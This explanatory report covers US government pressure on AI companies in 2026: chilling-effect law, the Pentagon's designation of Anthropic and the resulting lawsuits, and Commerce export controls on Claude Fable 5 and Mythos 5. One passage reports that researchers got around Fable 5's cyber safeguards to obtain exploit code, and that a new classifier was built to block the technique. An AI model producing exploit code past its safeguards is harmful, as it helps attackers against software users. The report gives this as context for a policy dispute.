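# Government pressure on AI companies and its chilling effect on corporate speech and civil liberties

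## What does it mean for government pressure to chill an AI company?

Governments buy AI systems, license and investigate the companies that build them, and criticise those companies in public. Officials can use any of these powers against a company because of what its leaders have said or the limits it has set on its products. A company that expects such treatment may stop speaking out or drop the limits without being ordered to. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people or companies hold back lawful speech or conduct because they fear punishment.

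The question became practical in 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) excluded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, after the company refused to lift two limits on military use. A federal court in California has ruled against the government, but a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, has ruled for it in a parallel case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full appeals court is likely to rehear the Washington case.

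A small business can be chilled in the same way. A café owner needs a permit for her pavement tables, which the town renews each spring. The man who runs the bar next door criticises the mayor in the local paper and loses his own permit a month later. She had planned to put up a poster against the mayor's parking scheme, but now she decides not to. Nobody has threatened her, and the poster would have been legal. She cannot tell whether the mayor had anything to do with the bar's permit, but she does not want to risk losing hers.

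The US Supreme Court developed the idea in cases about suspected communists, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), it struck down loyalty oaths so vague that Washington State's employees could not know what they were swearing to, and said that a threat of sanctions may deter "almost as potently" as the sanctions themselves. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a libel case from the same year, Justice Arthur Goldberg wrote of "the chilling effect of the Alabama libel laws" on speech about race relations, as quoted in Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect*. The glossary of FIRE, a free-speech organisation, links the term to fear of breaking "a law or regulation". That definition is too narrow for a company that sells to the government, because the company may fear losing a contract more than being fined.

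### What a company may hold back

Government pressure can deter an AI company from criticising officials in public, from campaigning on policy, and from making or keeping safety commitments. A chief executive who calls a minister's demand reckless is criticising an official. One who publishes an essay supporting a law on AI weapons is campaigning on policy, even if the essay mentions no official. A safety commitment is a limit that a company sets on its own models or conduct in a published policy, a contract or a public promise. When companies stop criticising officials or campaigning on policy, legislators and the public hear less from people who know the systems well. When a company abandons a safety commitment, somebody can use its model for a purpose the company thought it unfit for.

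The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government, but not private parties, from abridging the freedom of speech. A bank that drops an AI supplier because it dislikes the chief executive's politics does not violate the Constitution. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, points out that job loss, ostracism and violence can all silence people, but when private parties inflict these harms, any remedy lies in other areas of law. The amendment also restricts government from doing more than censoring speech. According to *The First Amendment on Thin Ice*, an essay from the watchdog group POGO, it generally protects against official activity that could dissuade people from speaking, even where nothing formally stops them.

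Corporations hold these rights too. FIRE and four allies base this point on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media platforms select and moderate posts, in their court filing supporting Anthropic, *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). They also argue that the way a company trains a model, and the policy it writes on the model's use, are themselves expression. A court can protect an AI company's public statements without accepting that argument. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the protected speech was what Anthropic had told officials and the public about its limits and the reasons for them.

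Safety commitments are in a weaker position than criticism or advocacy, because a refusal to sell on certain terms looks more like business conduct than like speech. The D.C. Circuit majority made this distinction. In the passages that the law professor Eugene Volokh excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had acted because the company would not accept a contract term, not because of that advocacy. On this view, a company can lose business by insisting on a limit even if it is free to argue for one.

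A company's refusal of contract terms and its public advocacy are hard to separate in practice. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did both in one published statement. He rejected the Pentagon's contract term, argued that today's AI cannot safely handle some uses, and warned that AI can in some cases undermine democratic values. Pentagon officials treated the company's public statements as hostility.

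### Limits on paper and limits in the model

A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids customers from using a model for stated purposes. A technical safeguard is built into the model or the software around it and changes what the system does. Anthropic uses both, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described. The company trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably. On the commercial version, it also runs monitors that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a policy that prohibits certain uses.

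Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a weaker monitor. It records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it does not affect the model's behaviour. The usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

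A customer soon notices whether a limit is built into the model or set by the usage terms. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. A usage restriction never blocks a prompt. It works only to the extent that the customer follows it, and the company can remove it by signing new terms, whereas changing the model itself means training a new one. An official who wants a usage restriction removed therefore has to get the company's management to agree, which makes such restrictions an obvious target for pressure.

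### The government as customer and as regulator

As a customer, the government may choose an AI supplier because its model is cheaper, better, or free of conditions on its use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, accepted that the Pentagon was free to pick its AI vendor, and its earlier injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. But when the government grants licences, opens investigations, or forbids transactions, it is acting as a regulator, with power over people who never agreed to do business with it, and it may not use that power to punish opinions.

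The government's freedom as a customer is also limited. FIRE cites *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a rubbish haulier who had criticised the county board. The Supreme Court held that government may not withhold a benefit on grounds that infringe free speech, even from someone not entitled to it. Courts still give the government more latitude as a buyer than as a regulator, and it has been reluctant to say how far that latitude extends. At the California hearing, its lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether it could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President.

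The scope of a government action is the clearest sign of whether officials are acting as customers or regulators. A department that stops buying a product is acting as a customer, but it is acting as a regulator if it tells its suppliers to cut all ties with the product's maker, even on work unrelated to the government. Lin considered the measures against Anthropic regulatory largely for this reason.

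Sincere doubts about a supplier are harder to tell apart from retaliation when the product is an AI model than when it is a truck. A buyer can take a truck apart, but nobody can work out from a model's internal numbers how it will behave in every situation, and tests cover only some situations. At the D.C. Circuit hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The buyer therefore has to decide whether it trusts the maker, based partly on the maker's public statements. A newspaper interview can give one official a sincere reason to doubt the maker and give another a pretext for punishing it as a critic.

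Opacity alone cannot justify treating Anthropic differently, since all models of this kind are opaque. The government conceded in California that Claude was in itself no riskier than other "black box" models. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a loss of "trust", which the government attributed partly to the company's hostility in the press. When a buyer distrusts only the suppliers that have criticised it, its behaviour is hard to distinguish from that of a regulator punishing opinions.

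An AI model also reflects its makers' views. Anthropic trains Claude against written principles on matters such as privacy and political freedom, so a purchaser who objects to the model's behaviour may be objecting to an opinion that people at the company hold. FIRE's conclusion that a demand to change the model is compelled speech seems too strong for an ordinary purchase, because a department that asks for a differently trained model and goes elsewhere if it cannot get one has compelled nobody. The argument is more persuasive when the penalty for refusing goes beyond the lost sale. That happens easily with AI, because defence contractors build general-purpose models into their own products, so a government decision about what to buy soon restricts what contractors may buy as well.

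### Likely effect, motive and actual silence

Arguments about chilling effects often conflate three questions: whether the action would deter a reasonable speaker from continuing to speak, whether officials meant it as a punishment or a warning, and whether anyone actually held back.

In the café owner's town, a permit lost so soon after a critical letter would make most traders careful. The mayor may not have intended that, since the bar may simply have been blocking the pavement. What the café owner left in the drawer shows that someone did hold back. Whether pressure would deter most people, whether the official meant it to, and whether anyone actually held back are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. An official can set out to silence a critic and produce only an ill-tempered post that frightens no one. An investigation opened in good faith can frighten a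 whole industry. A threat that would silence most companies may fail against one that is stubborn or rich enough to keep talking.

Courts consider the likely effect of the government's actions separately from the motive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a test that requires a plaintiff to show that the government's actions would chill "a person of ordinary firmness" and that protected speech was a substantial motive for them. The D.C. Circuit asks whether the government took a "materially adverse action" and then whether speech caused it. Reason reports that the majority found an adverse action but did not find that speech caused it. Neither test requires the plaintiff to have stopped speaking, which is sensible because a company that sues the government in open court is clearly still speaking.

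The government did not dispute that its measures against Anthropic would deter an ordinary speaker. Lin also drew on briefs in which trade associations said their members feared similar treatment and 38 people who work on AI warned of a chill on professional debate. This is good evidence of how a reasonable speaker would react, but much weaker evidence that any particular company withheld a statement.

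### Why feeling deterred is not enough to sue

Someone who holds back because of what the government did to somebody else, or might do later, faces an obstacle before a court will consider the merits of their claim. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies. The Supreme Court reads this to require "standing," meaning that the plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury caused by the defendant's conduct.

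The leading decision on chill is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After the Detroit disorders of 1967, Army Intelligence began collecting information on public activities that it thought might lead to unrest. Most of it came from the news media and other publications, and some from agents who noted who spoke at public meetings. The Army stored the reports in a computer data bank. The plaintiffs argued that the mere existence of this system chilled their political speech, but the Court rejected their claim by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that indirect deterrence can violate the First Amendment. In the earlier cases, however, the government had used power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory in nature", and the person complaining was subject to it. These plaintiffs knew only that the Army was gathering information, and feared what it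 might do next. Burger wrote that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

The plaintiffs' own lawyer had not helped their case when he told the trial judge that they were not "cowed and chilled" themselves, but represented millions of less courageous Americans. His remark shows a problem with the rule, because the people most silenced by fear are the least likely to sue. Justice William Douglas, in dissent, dismissed the objection to standing as "too transparent for serious argument". He pointed to allegations that the Army had sent undercover agents into civilian groups and kept files on the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People.

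The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) were lawyers and human rights, labour and media organisations who talked to people abroad whom US intelligence might target under a 2008 surveillance law. They said they had acted on their fear of surveillance by giving up some phone and email conversations and taking costly precautions to protect others. They too lost by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". He reasoned that these plaintiffs would be harmed only if the government targeted their contacts, used this law and not another, obtained the surveillance court's approval, succeeded in the interception, and caught the plaintiffs' own conversations. Precautions against such an uncertain harm did not count as injury, because otherwise anyone could acquire standing to sue by spending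 money on them. Alito conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but he thought the plaintiffs fell short of that as well.

Both decisions concern who may sue, and neither found that nobody was deterred. Burger ruled as he did partly because he feared that courts would become "virtually continuing monitors of the wisdom and soundness of Executive action". Deterrence is also hard to prove, since anyone can claim to be afraid and a judge has little means of testing the claim. Plaintiffs do better when the government has already done something that affects them. Alito contrasted the case before him with *Meese v. Keene* (1987), in which a state legislator wanted to show three films that the government had already labelled "political propaganda". The legislator had given detailed sworn statements about the risk to his reputation and career.

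For AI companies, the rule distinguishes between a company the government has targeted and those that have only watched. Anthropic could point to a formal designation that named it and to agencies that had cut off its products. A rival that read the news and quietly left a usage restriction out of its next government contract would be much more like the plaintiffs in *Laird*. Unless officials threaten that company too, a court will probably consider its silence only as background to someone else's claim.

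## What happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic?

The government and Anthropic agree on most of what happened but disagree about why. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its August 2026 order. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and some defence contractors built Claude into what they sold to the government.

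By then, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets firms for classified work, had reviewed Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In August Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to supply all three branches of government.

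Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare applied throughout this period. Lin found no evidence in the record that any official considered the company a supply chain risk before the dispute became public, so it is hard to believe that the two restrictions had alarmed the Pentagon from the start. The Pentagon was still free to reject them later, since a customer may want fewer conditions once it plans to use a product more widely.

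### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. In their place it wanted a term that would let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

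Amodei objected to the surveillance use because he thought the law itself was inadequate. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) says that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A term allowing any lawful use would not prevent this. He objected to the weapons use mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human involved, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

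Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully follow human intentions.

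The memorandum named no AI company, and the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic for the same term since the autumn, so the demand can't have been a punishment for anything Amodei published in 2026. This doesn't settle whether the Pentagon's later response to his refusal was a punishment.

### From private emails to an ultimatum

Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, including its use in surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. Newspapers were also reporting on the negotiations from unnamed sources, and quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise" in their emails, which stayed courteous. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals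 came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's operational expertise.

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. The government did not dispute Heck's account.

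Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which allows the government to exclude it from procurement. He also said he would bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

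Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was indispensable. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a department can need a product and distrust its maker. But compelling Anthropic to keep supplying Claude would have left the Pentagon dependent on a company it supposedly feared might sabotage it, so the threats make more sense as bargaining pressure than as a judgement about security.

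The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, defended the demand on 26 February as "simple" and "common-sense", as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*. He said no company would dictate how the Pentagon made operational decisions. Amodei refused the same day in a published statement setting out his objections. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", but accepted that the Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier and promised to help it switch without disrupting military operations.

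### What the three government actions ordered

President Donald Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once and never do business with the company again, though agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

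The ban covered agencies with no connection to defence. In its preliminary opinion of 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which the ban would prevent from using Claude to design its website.

Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after Trump's post. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over military operations, and he directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately, although Anthropic was to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The ban was a secondary boycott, an order that third parties stop dealing with a company if they want government business. Read literally,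 it would have stopped an Army uniform supplier from using Claude even in its work for other customers.

Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts thought the supply chain statutes did not support such a boycott. The government later stopped defending the boycott as a binding order. According to S&P Global, government lawyer Eric Hamilton said at a March hearing that Defense Secretary Hegseth's post had no legal effect, although the designation Hegseth ordered in it did. Contractors could not have known this on 27 February, when Hegseth had just told them that his decision was final.

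The formal designation came in letters dated 3 March, which Anthropic received the next day. Hegseth used two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), dates from 2010 and applies only to the Pentagon. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), is part of a 2018 law on supply chain security across the government. Both define the risk as sabotage or similar interference with government systems. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, states that Congress passed the 2018 law with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE in mind. As far as Anthropic knew, no official had used Section 4713 before. The only known use of the wider 2018 law was against a Swiss company with ties to the Kremlin.

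The letters were much narrower than the posts. Under Section 3252, Hegseth barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons, as a contractor or subcontractor. Under Section 4713, he imposed every exclusion the statute allows on all the Anthropic products it covers, which shut the company out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts generally. Neither designation directly bound other agencies or forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business, though a Section 4713 designation can lead an interagency council to consider a government-wide ban. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (5 March 2026), Amodei told customers that the designation covered Claude only when they used it as a direct part of a Pentagon contract.

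On 19 March the government told the D.C. Circuit that contractors could not use Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts. In California, government lawyers said that a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Both statements can be right, because the second concerned only Section 3252. But contractors were subject to both designations, so to be safe they had to follow the stricter reading.

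The paperwork was dated and signed after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, and the officials whose recommendation the statutes require signed it on 3 March, four days after the announcement. That week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts.

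### Agencies comply while the talks go on

Other agencies acted without waiting for a formal document. On the evening of Trump's post or soon after, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", "per POTUS". On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. On Monday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, also citing the President's direction.

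The orders also interrupted work in progress. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, told its teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and Homeland Security staff had instructions to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall. A few agencies took only interim measures or no relevant action. Still, a social media post had been enough to make most of the government drop a supplier within about a week. State and the Treasury cited the President's instruction as their reason, not a fault in the product.

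The contract talks were still under way on the morning of 4 March, two days after the date on Michael's risk memorandum. In an email to Amodei that morning about the latest draft, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here", and said he hoped the new wording would work because he was running out of time. Anthropic received the designation letters later that day.

Lin found it difficult to reconcile this email with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company that posed an unacceptable risk. The government instead argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had been angry about Anthropic's speech. The email gives that argument some support, since it shows that a contract term still mattered to the Pentagon. But it also weakens the claim about sabotage, because better contract wording would do little to protect the Pentagon from a supplier that meant to tamper with its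 models.

### The reasons each side gave

Michael's memorandum is the Pentagon's fullest statement of its case. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. By his account, a manageable negotiation became a security threat in stages, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operational decisions, used the talks for publicity, became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. In its first court rebuttal, on 17 March, the Pentagon said that giving Anthropic access to its "warfighting infrastructure" would create an "unacceptable risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

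Some of these charges are weaker than they first appear. Michael explained the "approval role" by citing a 4 December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the restrictions. The charge about questioning during an operation referred to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Michael did not say what the executive had asked or identify any attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

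The government's weakest claim was that Anthropic could interfere with its models remotely. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. By August the government had backed away from that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

The Pentagon's better argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is that a commander should not have to call a company during an operation to ask whether an exception applies, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters. That is a good reason to insist on "all lawful uses" and to buy from another supplier if the first won't agree, but it does not justify the secondary boycott.

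Anthropic said in its D.C. Circuit brief that it had never contested the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers. It objected that Hegseth had used a law meant for saboteurs to punish it for its public statements and its position in the negotiations. A real saboteur, it argued, would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and done the damage in secret. This argument is convincing against the charge of covert hostility, but less so against the worry that Anthropic might act on its principles at a critical moment for the Pentagon.

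Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using the supposedly dangerous product for six more months. The military was reportedly using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran, so stopping abruptly would also have been risky. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than the email of 4 March.

Amodei was blunter in an internal memorandum to staff on 27 February, which a news site published on 4 March. He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. He also dismissed the safeguards in a new Pentagon deal with Anthropic's rival OpenAI as "safety theater". The government later cited the memorandum in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but nothing suggests that officials knew of it when they made the designation.

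### Two lawsuits on one day

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. Under the 2018 law, a company challenges an exclusion by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore challenged the Section 4713 designation there. That route does not cover Section 3252, so Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in the federal trial court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's secondary boycott.

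The California suit was broader. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) named the Pentagon and the agencies that had stopped doing business with it, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists five counts. Three alleged retaliation for speech, denial of due process, and presidential action beyond any legal authority. The other two alleged breaches of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to stay within their powers and explain their actions.

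Because the dispute was split between two courts, one designation remained in place after Lin ruled for Anthropic in August and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Working together on Mythos

On 7 April, less than a month after suing, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to defend computer systems against attack using its new Mythos model. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials for what Anthropic described as "productive and constructive" talks about working together. Lin cited news reports from about that time that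 the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were already deploying it.

The government gave the California court no evidence to explain why it would work this closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Agencies may have disagreed, or officials may have seen less danger in a tool for finding software flaws than in one for planning operations. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the Section 4713 designation was in force at the time.

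Cooperation later became more limited. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a version of the model after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In early September, Michael insisted that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

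The Pentagon was also still moving its classified work to other suppliers, although the six months that Trump and Hegseth had allowed ended in late August. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the department's technology chief said on about 10 September that 90% of the work had already been moved. A day later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to moving the rest.

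## What other means of pressure have officials used on AI companies?

The Pentagon's designation restricted what one supplier could sell to the military. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and forced Anthropic to withdraw two products from all its customers. Officials have also put political conditions into civilian AI contracts, investigated AI companies, and made requests without issuing formal orders. Most of these measures have a plausible public purpose, but each gives a company some reason to be careful about what it says or promises.

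### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

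The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It warned that applying the standard behind this order to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

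Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the letter, a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

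Lawyers doubted that these powers extended that far. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also told industry in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Lutnick had skipped the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey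 Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The severity of the bypass is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. But administration officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.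 Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* noted that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it ordinary defensive research, not a "jailbreak".

Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts did not share its concern, at least by the end of June. The department has not published an evaluation showing what they thought on the 12th.

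Officials also blamed the company's attitude. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and damaged trust. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had not refused to fix anything. Nearly all these accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in being believed.

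The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed.

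The settlement pushed Anthropic towards stricter safeguards, so it is a poor example of officials punishing a safety commitment. The danger is that companies and researchers will become less candid about risks. Anthropic had told the public that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely, and the digital rights group EFF argues that this helped create the fears later used to justify the controls. If the government can use a company's warnings as grounds for taking its product off the market, the company's lawyers will want milder warnings. Amazon's experience could similarly make researchers hesitate to report a weakness if the report might shut down a partner's product.

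A company that needs Lutnick to stay satisfied also has reason to stay on good terms with him. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public only weeks before the order, when bad news from Washington could be especially expensive. In a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, the policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer compared the power to a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab and expected companies to delay new models because of it. Neither is a natural ally of Anthropic, and both treat its regulatory strategy as open to criticism.

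The innocent explanation for the order is that officials had a few hours to judge a serious report about an unusually capable system. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export controls, treats the episode as a familiar problem. If officials control too little, adversaries get the technology, and if they control too much, foreign buyers turn to other suppliers. He doesn't suggest a political motive. Nearly 80 security specialists signed an open letter objecting that the order took good tools away from defenders, and that objection doesn't depend on a political motive either.

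### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. Officials cited security and wanted time to finish a framework for testing new models. No statute required OpenAI to wait, and officials did not claim otherwise.

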